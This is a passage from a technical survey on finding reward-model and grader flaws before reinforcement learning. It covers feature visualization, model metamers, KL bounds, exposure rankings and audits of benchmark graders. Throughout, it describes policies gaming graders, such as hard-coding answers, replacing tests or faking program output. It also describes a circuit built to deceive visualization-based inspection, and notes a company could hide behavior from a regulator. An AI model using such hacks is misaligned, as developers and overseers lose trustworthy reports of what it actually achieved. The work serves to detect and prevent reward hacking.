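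*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used an image generator as its prior. Like Booth and colleagues' sampler, it searched the generator's latent space, but it maximized a unit's activation instead of sampling. The pictures were much more realistic than earlier ones but had little variety, and Nguyen and colleagues note that each unit's pictures resembled the nine real images that activated it most. *Feature Visualization* points out that a strong prior also makes it hard to tell what the classifier has learned. If the picture shows a whole bell pepper, the classifier may have learned the shape of peppers, or the generator may have supplied it.

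### How reliable are the visualizations?

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, started by building networks that mislead anyone who uses the method. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1, an image classifier. Inside the circuit, a detector $E$ outputs 1 for natural images and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualization. If $F$ is a unit that responds to feathers, $D$ is one that responds to donuts and $k$ is a large constant, the circuit in effect computes

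$$A = \max(0,\, D - kE) + \max(0,\, F - k(1-E))$$

On a photograph, $E = 1$ and $A$ equals $F$, so the network behaves as before. During visualization, $E = 0$ and $A$ equals $D$, so the picture shows a donut. In this way, the researchers gave every unit in the last layer another unit's picture, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second trick used extra units instead of a detector. These units stay inactive on photographs but respond to the much stronger activations that visualization produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then yielded nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy.

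A company could use such a circuit to hide a model's behavior from a regulator. Samples from the starting language model would be harder to fake. The policy writes the same kind of text early in training, so a circuit that changed the samples' scores would also change the reward.

A related problem is that ordinary networks can process visualizations of a class differently from photographs of it. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that the two produce in each layer of Inception-V1, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third.

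This objection is serious if the goal is to explain how a network handles ordinary inputs. It matters less for finding reward hacks, because a trained policy may also produce unusual inputs and get high scores for them.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a function's extremes can reveal. Someone who knows where a function reaches its maximum and minimum, and both values, can guess the midpoint of those values for every other input and never be wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks in general, no method using only this information can guarantee a smaller error, because another network with the same extremes could behave quite differently in between. The same is true even for functions that only ever increase. This is a worst-case result, so feature visualizations can still be useful, and the researchers recommend them for exploring a network but not for confirming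 a hypothesis about it. An audit by sampling has a more modest aim and doesn't need to predict the score of any particular input.

### Searching for text

Language models took longer because text has no pixels to nudge. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which swaps tokens with the help of derivatives, much as Greedy Coordinate Gradient does. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens and a unit with activation $f(t)$, it maximizes

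$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \ln p_0(t)$$

where $p_0$ is the language model's own probability for the text. EPO keeps several texts at once, each with its own $\lambda$, so the results range from fluent text that activates the unit weakly to gibberish that activates it strongly.

If a reward replaced $f$, the best text of length $n$ would be the peak of the tilted distribution with $\beta = \lambda/n$. The fluency term is therefore weaker than it looks for long responses. A $\lambda$ of 10 gives $\beta = 1$ for ten tokens but $\beta = 0.02$ for 500, where a small gain in score outweighs a very large loss of plausibility.

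*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that token-swapping searches often get stuck and that their results depend strongly on the starting text. Its method first grows several separate groups of short texts by appending or inserting tokens to which the language model assigns high probability, and keeps the texts that activate the target most. It then alternates between swaps chosen with derivatives and swaps drawn from the model's predictions. Texts from different groups don't compete, which preserves some variety. With ten-token prompts and about 80 seconds per run, the method beat EPO and two other methods on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

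The targets were directions found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to express activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. A direction often corresponds to a single topic or pattern. The same method could target a reward model's score instead. Zhang and colleagues' search for high-scoring gibberish already did this, though for a different purpose. Visualizing an internal direction would help explain a flaw only if that direction affects the score, and finding such directions requires other tools.

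### Reading a reward model from the inside

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, offers a set of such tools for open reward models. They don't synthesize inputs. They take a response that somebody already has and break its score into parts, using the fact that a typical reward model ends in a linear layer:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

Here $h$ is the list of final activations, $w$ is a fixed list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total that ends up as $h$, so the score is a sum of contributions, one from each component. Similarly, if $d_i$ is one of a sparse autoencoder's directions, $w \cdot d_i$ measures how much it raises the score. In principle, an auditor could pick the directions with the largest effect and then visualize them. Nadaf lists picking the directions as a next step.

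The contributions are exact, but in Nadaf's tests they were a poor guide to which components caused the score. Nadaf compared them with patching, which replaces one component's activations with those from a rejected response and measures how far the score moves. In one test on Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer's feed-forward component contributed the most, 5.60 points, yet patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first layer's feed-forward component moved the score by 30.31 points. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged −0.26 for this model and −0.03 for ArmoRM. Each average comes from only three pairs of responses, so the exact values mean little.

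The library also includes quick tests for known hacks, but their results conflict. In one test, the Skywork model scored confident wording much lower than its counterpart. In another, Nadaf added a "confidence" direction to the model's activations, and the score went up. The first test used only two pairs of responses, so its result could be due to chance. The second is also doubtful, because adding a "hedging" direction raised the score too, although the two are near opposites. Both directions may contain some general sign of quality.

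Nadaf proposes the experiment that would matter most for an audit, but it has not yet been run. It would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the library to predict which quality a policy will sacrifice, then train a policy to check the prediction. The evidence for feature visualization is also indirect, since Geirhos and colleagues studied image classifiers and Cardoso and colleagues studied a general language model, not reward models. None of these experiments measured how many reward hacks a method finds before training.

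### Reconstructing training data

In computer security, model inversion usually means recovering training data from a model's outputs. Suppose a company trains a face recognition model on photographs of its customers. An attacker who can see the model's probabilities may try to reconstruct one customer's face. A common approach uses an image generator $G$ that has learned what faces look like in general, and searches for the latent vector

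$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big[\ln p(c \mid G(z)) + \lambda \ln p(z)\big]$$

The first term rewards faces the model confidently identifies as customer $c$, and the second keeps the latent vector plausible. With $\lambda = 1$, the result is the peak of $p(z)\,p(c \mid G(z))$, a distribution much like those latent-space samplers draw from.

The attack succeeds if the face looks like the customer, which an auditor would count as a correct approval. Both terms favor typical members of the class, because the classifier is usually most confident about clear examples and the generator produces ordinary faces more readily than odd ones. The generator-based visualizations also tended to resemble the real images that activated a unit most. The attack fails when it produces a false approval, a face that the model confidently assigns to the customer but a person would not. Removing a class from the generator's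 training data, as Booth and colleagues did with bags, directs almost the same search toward false approvals.

The equivalent for a reward model would be to reconstruct the kind of response that raters chose. This might expose a bias in the preference data, such as raters favoring long lists. But it would not guide the search toward responses that raters would have rejected.

### Matching internal activations

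Model inversion can also mean matching a network's internal activations. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, call this feature inversion. If $g(x)$ is the list of activations at some layer for a reference image $x$, the search looks for

$$x' = \arg\min_{u} \,\| g(x) - g(u) \|$$

starting from random noise. When the distance is close to zero and $x'$ differs from $x$, the result is a model metamer. The name comes from research on color vision, where two different mixtures of light can look identical because they excite the eye's three kinds of color sensor equally.

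In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks ignore the same differences that people do. They made metamers of photographs at several stages of ten image classifiers. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the original photograph's far more closely than random pairs of training images matched each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph. About 20 people per experiment then saw each image briefly and sorted it into one of 16 categories.

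People recognized the metamers from early stages, which looked much like the originals. People's accuracy fell at later stages and ended near chance (6.25 percent with 16 categories), but the networks still recognized these images as accurately as the photographs. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, and the researchers found no reliable pattern in people's wrong answers. Image networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did two speech recognition networks tested with recorded words.

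Feather and colleagues left out a regularizer because it would have made the images look more natural and hidden the mismatch they wanted to measure. When they added a smoothness penalty to one network's search, people recognized more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural images.

Adversarial training helped more but didn't close the gap. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, how well a network resisted attacks didn't correlate significantly with how recognizable its metamers were. A developer therefore can't treat resistance to adversarial attacks as evidence that a scorer ignores only harmless differences.

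People's judgments also depend on how they view the images. In Harrington and Deza's experiment, 12 people used their peripheral vision to view images matched to an adversarially trained network. The farther out the images appeared, the more trouble people had telling them from the originals, until they did little better than chance. People almost always spotted the images matched to an ordinary network. Raters who skim long responses may similarly miss differences that a careful judge would notice.

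### What equal activations imply

A metamer shows an auditor which differences a model ignores. If a reward model's final activations are the same for a good answer and a bad one, the linear layer must give both the same score. For a near match, the scores can differ only slightly:

$$|r(x,y) - r(x,y')| = |w \cdot (h - h')| \le \|w\|\,\|h - h'\|$$

So if the good answer scores well above the threshold, the model also approves a close metamer of it. That approval is false if a careful judge rejects the metamer.

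Different activations can produce the same score. For example, with weights $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$, the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$ both score 3. The metamers of a response are therefore only part of its level set. Level Set Traversal keeps a classifier's confidence steady but lets the activations change, so the terrier-like images it finds need not be metamers of the goose.

This distinction affects what an auditor can do about a false approval. Beigi and colleagues' detector could distinguish many exploits from honest responses with similar scores because it read the reward model's final activations, which differed. But no detector reading the same layer could distinguish an exact metamer from its reference, because the network has discarded the difference by that point.

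Matching activations is much stricter than matching a score, but it still leaves a vast number of inputs. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give $d - r$ as the number of independent directions in which an input can change without affecting the activations. Here $d$ is the number of values in the input and $r$ is the rank of the matrix of derivatives, which can't exceed the number of activations. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, Level Set Traversal holds one output steady, which leaves 150,527 directions. Holding steady all 2,048 activations just before ResNet-50's output layer still leaves at least 148,480.

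The formula assumes that inputs vary smoothly, but a response is made of tokens, so it might have no exact metamer. An auditor would then have to settle for a near one, found with token swaps like EPO's. The metamer experiments described here used images, sounds and graphs, so they don't show how well this would work on a text reward model. The search also doesn't sample metamers evenly, as Feather and colleagues point out, so it can't show how common such false approvals are.

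### Several networks at once

Feather and colleagues found that metamers from one network's late layers were usually unrecognizable to other networks too. This suggests that many of the differences a network ignores are quirks of that network. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, 2025) reasoned that an image matched to several networks at once should avoid those quirks. Their search cycles through the networks, taking ten steps at a time to match each one's activations, for 40,000 steps in total.

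Metamers from late layers became recognizable with a group of four convolutional networks, the traditional design for image classifiers. Other networks labeled them correctly 42 percent of the time on average, compared with less than 20 percent in most earlier experiments. Results varied widely (standard deviation 24 points), and the researchers measured recognition with networks, not people. Groups of vision transformers, a newer design, did not produce recognizable metamers. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks still tended to mislabel them.

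For an audit, comparing one model with several may be more useful than the pictures. A bad response that matches a good one in only one reward model suggests a flaw specific to that model. If it matches in several, the models share the flaw, and averaging their scores would not remove it.

Xu and colleagues looked for metamers in graph neural networks, which classify items partly by their links to other items. They used Cora, a standard dataset of scientific papers in which each paper has a list of the words it contains and links to the papers it cites. They kept the links, started from random word lists, and adjusted the lists until the network's first-layer activations matched those from the original lists. For a common type of network, the new word lists were only 11.4 percent similar to the originals, yet 96.4 percent of the papers kept their predicted label. When they varied the links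 instead, they found no metamers. Link structures almost identical to the original still changed about 20 percent of the labels. A network's predictions can evidently be insensitive to one kind of change and very sensitive to another, so an auditor should vary each part of an input separately.

Xu and colleagues interpret the word-list result as excessive invariance, but no person judged the altered papers, and one of their experiments suggests a milder interpretation. When they retrained six networks on word features taken from metamers for PubMed, another dataset of papers, accuracy on the original data fell by at most 4.6 percentage points. The altered features must have kept most of the information needed to classify the papers, despite their very low measured similarity to the originals, so low similarity between two inputs is not enough to show that one is a false approval.

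Metamers reveal only differences that don't affect a model's response. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2025) instead measured differences that people don't notice. A program alters a photograph along directions taken from a network, a person reports whether the change is visible, and the program uses the answer to adjust the next image. An auditor could use a similar procedure to find edits that change a reward model's score but that readers don't notice.

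### Inputs on which two models disagree

A metamer is a pair of inputs that one model treats alike. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, instead synthesized single images that two models classify differently. If model $A$ should see class $a$ and model $B$ should see class $b$, their search maximizes

$$\min\big\{\,p_A(a \mid x),\; 1 - p_A(b \mid x),\; p_B(b \mid x),\; 1 - p_B(a \mid x)\,\big\}$$

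Suppose $A$ gives an image a 0.90 probability of containing a 3 and 0.05 of containing a 7, while $B$ gives 0.10 and 0.80. The four terms are 0.90, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, so the image scores 0.80. Golan and colleagues used images that scored at least 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about each such image, and we can know this without a correct label.

The method works well for comparing models that ordinary tests can't separate. Nine classifiers of handwritten digits agreed on almost all natural examples, so Golan and colleagues showed 30 people 720 controversial images and 100 natural ones. When both models in a pair had learned only to map images to labels, the controversial images were mostly meaningless to people, which counted against both models. This was also true of a network whose training data contained many images that weren't digits. A model that learned to generate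 each digit, and classified images by how well it could reproduce them, came closest to human judgments, though no model matched those judgments fully.

For two reward models, a natural version compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$\min\big\{\,\sigma\big(r_A(y_1) - r_A(y_2)\big),\; \sigma\big(r_B(y_2) - r_B(y_1)\big)\,\big\}$$

Each prompt's offset cancels. At a value of 0.75, model $A$ predicts that at least 75 percent of raters would prefer $y_1$, and model $B$ predicts at most 25 percent. Whatever the true share is, at least one model must be off by 25 percentage points or more. A person still has to read the two responses to find out which.

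Adv-RM runs a one-sided version of this search, looking for responses that its target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. Golan and colleagues' version treats the models equally, so it can expose flaws in either. Both methods miss flaws that the two models share.

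## Which flaws will a policy find in training?

A search may turn up dozens of false approvals, while a policy may exploit only one or two of them, which a developer with limited time would want to fix first. Flaws that the starting model almost never triggers still matter, because a trained policy can learn to exploit a flaw that is too rare to show up in thousands of samples.

### How far a policy must move

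Let $S$ be a set of responses that share a flaw. The starting model $\pi_0$ writes a response in $S$ with probability $p$, and the trained policy $\pi$ does so with probability $q$. The probability of any one response in $S$ is the probability of the whole set times that response's share of it, so $\pi(y) = q\,\pi(y \mid S)$ and $\pi_0(y) = p\,\pi_0(y \mid S)$. The same holds outside $S$, with $1-q$ and $1-p$. Putting these into the definition of the KL divergence gives

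$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} + q\,K_{\text{in}} + (1-q)\,K_{\text{out}}$$

where $K_{\text{in}}$ and $K_{\text{out}}$ are the divergences between the two models' relative proportions inside and outside $S$. Neither can be negative, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\ge\; q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

A policy moves exactly this far if it changes only how often it enters $S$ and leaves all the other proportions alone.

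For a flaw with $p = 10^{-6}$ and a policy that produces it half the time, the bound is $0.5 \ln 500{,}000 + 0.5 \ln 0.5$, or about 6.2 nats. A batch of 10,000 samples from the starting model would miss the same flaw 99 percent of the time. The table gives the bound and the miss rate for other flaws.

| How often the starting model shows the flaw | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it | Minimum nats for a policy to show it half the time |
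|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3.9 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6.2 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 9.7 |

If a flaw becomes a thousand times rarer, a sampler needs a thousand times as many samples, but the policy needs to move only about 3.5 nats farther.

The bound gives a minimum distance and doesn't imply that training will take the policy there. With a KL penalty, the extra reward has to be worth the move. Suppose every response in $S$ scores $\Delta$ points more than every other response. By the optimal-policy identity, the best policy multiplies the odds of $S$ by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so the flaw takes over half of all responses when

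$$\Delta = \beta \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

For a one-in-a-million flaw this is $13.8\,\beta$, or 1.4 points when $\beta = 0.1$. A pass/fail scorer gives at most 1 point, which would raise the flaw to only about 2 percent of responses, even on a prompt where every other response fails. A one-in-a-hundred flaw needs only 0.46 points, so the penalty limits rare flaws much more than common ones.

### Training without a KL penalty

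Developers often drop this penalty when training on pass/fail rewards, although *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some keep it for stability. The inequality still holds without it, but the policy is no longer penalized for changing, so in principle any lead in score is enough for a flaw to take over.

In practice, the flaws a policy finds depend on the length of the run, the learning rate and whether the policy ever writes the flawed response. A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step produces 76,800 responses. If the policy didn't change during the run, a flaw that appears in one response in a million would have a 7 percent chance of appearing at least once. But training on one prompt can make a flaw more common on others.

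*Wrong the Same Way* studied this effect in a tiny transformer that multiplies single digits. At the optimum with a KL penalty, a pass/fail reward multiplies the probability of every accepted response to a prompt by the same factor, so the share of hacks among accepted responses stays the same as in the starting model. Ordinary training changed that share. When each of the 64 prompts had its own accepted wrong answer, the share fell from 12.8 to 2.5 percent, because the other 63 prompts penalized that answer. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the share rose by 66 percentage points under the training algorithm GRPO. With a different algorithm and a cautious learning rate, it barely rose on average. Giving each prompt its own copy of the network removed the difference between shared and separate wrong answers.

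Errors that share a trick that works on every prompt are therefore more dangerous than the same number of unrelated errors. In both cases, a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward its starting mix of outputs, which doesn't always help. With unrelated errors, a strong penalty kept the share of hacks at its starting value but lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 percent.

Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the share to grow at a given moment in training. Let $h$ be the share of accepted responses that are hacks. Let $s_H$, $s_G$ and $s_N$ be the average directions in which to change the network's parameters to make hacks, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. If the policy follows the exact gradient of the reward, the share grows when

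$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\|s_H - s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if the changes that favor correct responses over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative and grows with $h$, so hacking can reinforce itself once it becomes common.

### Frequency times acceptance

A policy can learn a flaw only if it writes the flawed response and the scorer accepts it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two into a single number, called exposure:

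$$\text{exposure} = N \times p_f \times a_f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step, $p_f$ is how often the starting policy writes pattern $f$, and $a_f$ is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is the expected number of rewarded responses with pattern $f$ in the first step.

Researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems without a KL penalty, using language models as judges. Some of these judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. The model almost never wrote these strings on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first fine-tuned it on data in which 14 such patterns replaced some of the correct answers. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples.

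The policy learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. In another test, the judge accepted one planted pattern 90 percent of the time and another 61 percent. The policy exploited the one with the lower acceptance rate first because it wrote that pattern several times as often.

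These results favor plain sampling over methods that look for extremes. Exposure divided by $N$ is the chance that the starting model's next response is a false approval of a given kind. Samples that follow the base distribution within the approved set contain each kind in proportion to that chance. The kind a judge finds most often among them is therefore the one the policy should exploit first. Adversarial search can find a flaw but doesn't show how often the policy would trigger it. In these experiments, 4,000 samples, about 5 percent of a training run, were enough to identify every pattern that could win.

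The prompts matter as well. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting model solved once or twice in eight tries. GRPO measures each reward against the others in its group. If a group has eight responses and the judge accepts a share $a$ of them, an accepted response gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-a)}{8a}}$$

This is 1.9 when the judge accepts 20 percent and 0.7 when it accepts 64 percent, so a hack has much more influence where honest attempts usually fail. An audit that samples only prompts the model handles well could miss the flaws that will matter.

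Exposure predicts which flaw a policy finds first, but not which ones follow. In three of four runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern replaced the first before the run ended. The judge accepted the second pattern more often, which gave it an advantage once the first had filled most groups. Repairing only the top flaw causes only a short delay. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the winning pattern in two runs and trained again, another pattern took hold 10 steps later than the original had in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

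In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, but this isn't a safe limit, because the second patterns that replaced the first ones had started with exposures of only 0.89 to 1.46. The time a pattern needed was roughly proportional to one over its exposure, so a longer run could reach rarer ones. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a similar relationship in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a reward for including a word that wasn't in the prompt. "Midnight" appeared in 1.56 percent of stories before training and reached half of them in 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31 percent and took 45 steps, and "Tuesday" went from 0.16 to 47.7 percent in 100 steps.

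Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity is safe. The experiment supports this only for fairly common flaws. The starting rates are all multiples of 1/640, so the figure for "Tuesday" probably comes from one story in 640. At that rate, with 128 stories per step, the model would write the word about once every five steps at first. It would write a word that appears in one story in a million about once every 7,800 steps.

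In further experiments, the company combined the hidden reward for a word with a visible reward for following instructions. The model started using the word soonest when the visible task was impossible, but an easy task also sped it up. Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, found that nothing happened on easy problems. The results probably differ because a hidden bonus can still raise a response's reward when every response does the visible task perfectly, while a hack that fools a pass/fail judge earns no more than a correct answer.

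### Estimating the rate of a hack before it appears

Ranking flaws by exposure requires knowing how often the policy produces them. In 2026, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried using importance sampling to estimate this frequency for rare hacks.

The experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used programming problems with 26 types of exploit, each with a grader vulnerable to it and a secure grader for comparison. One vulnerable grader skips every test if the code contains a certain phrase. Another leaves the expected answers in a module that the submitted program can read. EleutherAI had planned to use reinforcement learning, but reports that Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. It therefore fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, an open OpenAI model, on examples of some exploits and measured how often the model used others.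 This was faster and more predictable, but the model was imitating hacks rather than discovering them through reward.

To make hacks more common, EleutherAI fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, on problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. When the donor was then allowed to reason, its reasoning often led toward an exploit. The program took the first few words of that reasoning and had the original model continue from there. Over $m$ attempts, the estimated rate is

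$$\hat P(\text{exploit}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{\pi(z_i)}{d(z_i)}$$

where $E_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(z_i)$ and $d(z_i)$ are the probabilities that the original model and the donor begin with the words $z_i$. If the donor begins a certain way once in 100 tries and the original model once in 10 million, each exploit that follows counts as one hundred-thousandth of an exploit.

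The table compares these estimates with rates that EleutherAI measured by running the model many times without borrowed reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

The first estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000. The measured rate at that point is uncertain, since it comes from two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap. The last two estimates are above 1, which is impossible for a probability and shows how noisy the correction weights are.

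EleutherAI found the likely cause by searching the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". The share of exploits whose reasoning had no such words fell from 62.5 percent at checkpoint 15 to 16.7 percent at checkpoint 44. Most early hacks seem to have been accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that happened to fool the grader. The donor's reasoning led to deliberate hacks, which the original model rarely attempted at that stage, so the sampler missed the usual route to an exploit.

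The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. For each type of exploit, EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the exploit rate would ever exceed 10 percent. With the later of two cutoffs, every type that emerged had a steeper slope than every type that didn't. Predictions made using reasoning written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 were no better than chance.

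The task was easy, though. The exploit emerged in six of the 16 cases, and eight of the ten where it did not came from models that had never trained on exploits. The slopes mostly had to distinguish a model learning to hack from one learning something else. Only the other two cases tested the harder question of which exploits a model would fail to pick up while learning others. A developer watching a real training run would face that question for every flaw, including ones nobody has thought to monitor.

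### Predicting when hacking takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the onset of a known hack, defined as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses use it. The data come from 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Depending on the setting, the model could hack by replacing the tests with its own or by writing code that returned the right answers only for the examples in the prompt.

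The initial hacking rate did not determine the onset. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. For the same starting policy, the time of onset also varied with the order of the prompts, the learning rate and the number of responses per prompt, and it differed even between runs with identical settings. These results are compatible with the success of exposure, which compares flaws within a single run, where they all share the same settings.

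The simulator ignores the network's parameters and keeps three probabilities for each prompt: that the response is correct, that it is a hack, and that it is something else. At each step it draws a batch of imaginary responses $B_t$ from these probabilities, then updates the whole table of probabilities $S_t$:

$$S_{t+1} \;\propto\; u(B_t) \odot S_t + v(B_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $u$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and $v$ adds new ones. Both depend on the whole batch, so a successful hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. Deng and colleagues fit $u$ and $v$ to a few real runs, then simulate a new training recipe many times to get a range of onset times.

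The program applies the update to log odds. Suppose a prompt starts with 20 percent correct responses, 1 percent hacks and 79 percent other failures. Adding 2 to the log odds of a hack against other failures multiplies the weight of hacks by 7.4. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 100 percent, hacks make up 6.9 percent of responses.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and predicted eight recipes for the larger one. The average error in the median onset was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. Five real runs can do worse because their onset times vary so much. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without it, the errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent. The simulator's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which a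 developer deciding when to stop a run would care about most. On a measure of error for the 20th percentile, the simulator scored 7.9 percent and the five real runs scored 8.3 percent.

The simulator also helped choose the order of the prompts. Four orders selected this way delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6 percent compared with four standard orders. Hacking began earlier when training started with easy prompts or sampled more responses per prompt.

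Ranking flaws by frequency alone can be misleading. When the model could pass by satisfying only the visible examples, ordinary faulty programs were at first much more common than programs with hard-coded answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Hard-coding works on almost any problem, while a particular bug may pass on only one. Shared errors may have had the same advantage over scattered ones in the multiplication experiment. The simulator needs a detector for the hack and some runs where the hack has already appeared, so it can't reveal a flaw that nobody has found.

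### Auditing graders before training

When the grader is an ordinary program, agents can look for loopholes by trying to cheat it. Anthropic says that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance, and it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misbehavior. Several 2026 audits show how common such loopholes are.

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models tasks from five collections of command-line problems. They told the models to pass without solving the tasks, but didn't show them the graders' code. One task asked for a virtual display that supported three screen resolutions. An agent passed by replacing the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected ones. A language model judged which passes were hacks, and a manual check of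 49 hackable tasks found no false alarms.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher hit rate for tasks of the same kind. Both papers report 3,632 successful hacks, so they probably describe the same audit, counted in different ways.

A judge can also mistake a correct solution for a hack. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) checks for this by running each fix the grader accepted alongside the reference fix and comparing their behavior. Without this check, the audit would have called 14 of 49 tasks hackable instead of 11. The table gives the hit rates from all three papers.

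| Tasks | Attacker | Hackable |
|---|---|---|
| Five command-line collections (Zhong and colleagues) | Three leading models | 323 of 1,968 (16%) |
| Five command-line collections (Zeng and colleagues) | Three leading models | 409 of 1,860 (22%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (Rajan) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (Rajan) | Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | 58% of 49 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 (Rajan) | One-shot attack | 23 of 100 (23%) |
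| DeepSWE (Rajan) | One-shot attack | 9 of 112 (8%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (Rajan) | Agents attempting to cheat | 0 of 61 |

A hit rate depends on the attacker as well as the grader, as the two results for SWE-bench Verified show. Those results also include harmless differences in behavior. Only 22 percent of tasks had a fix from Sonnet 5.5 that differed from the reference on a case the task described. By the $3/n$ rule, finding no hacks in 61 tasks is consistent with almost 5 percent of tasks being hackable.

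Other audits test the grader more directly. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) introduces BenchJack, an agent that checks a benchmark against a list of known flaws and then writes a working hack. Rajan reports that BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) feeds altered answers to a grader and to a stricter version of it, and records where their results differ. The bugs it describes include accepting the first number in a response and treating printed text as proof that a program works.

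These hit rates don't predict how often a policy will hack, because the attackers were trying to cheat. Rajan also examined ordinary solutions that had passed their tests and become training data for a programming agent. Of 873 that differed from the reference fix, a language model judged 60 (6.9 percent) to be wrong. One checked for the random seeds used by the tests and looked up the answers in a table prepared in advance.

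It is also unclear how much such errors harm training. Rajan cites an experiment in which leaky tests changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20 points. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites another in which making half the graders too permissive lowered true ability by 7 points. An audit can list loopholes, but a developer would still have to sample the starting policy on the same tasks to estimate which ones the policy is likely to exploit first.

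An audit can also find no flaws because the attacker is weak. Zeng and colleagues had a smaller model repeatedly attack and repair the graders for 102 command-line tasks, then tested them with Claude Opus 5. The repairs reduced Opus 5's success rate from 69.9 to 12.1 percent when it couldn't see the graders' code, but only from 99.3 to 63.1 percent when it could.

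## Does retraining on the found flaws work?

The obvious fix for a falsely approved input is to label it as bad and retrain the reward model. The retrained model usually rejects the inputs labeled this way, but the evidence is mixed on whether a policy trained on its scores behaves better.

### The whole loop in 2019

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated search, labeling and retraining together. Its method, ReQueST, learns a reward for an agent in an environment such as a racing game. A generative model of the environment, trained on random exploration, produces imaginary behavior. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward model trains on the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied, and an agent acts on the learned reward only after that.

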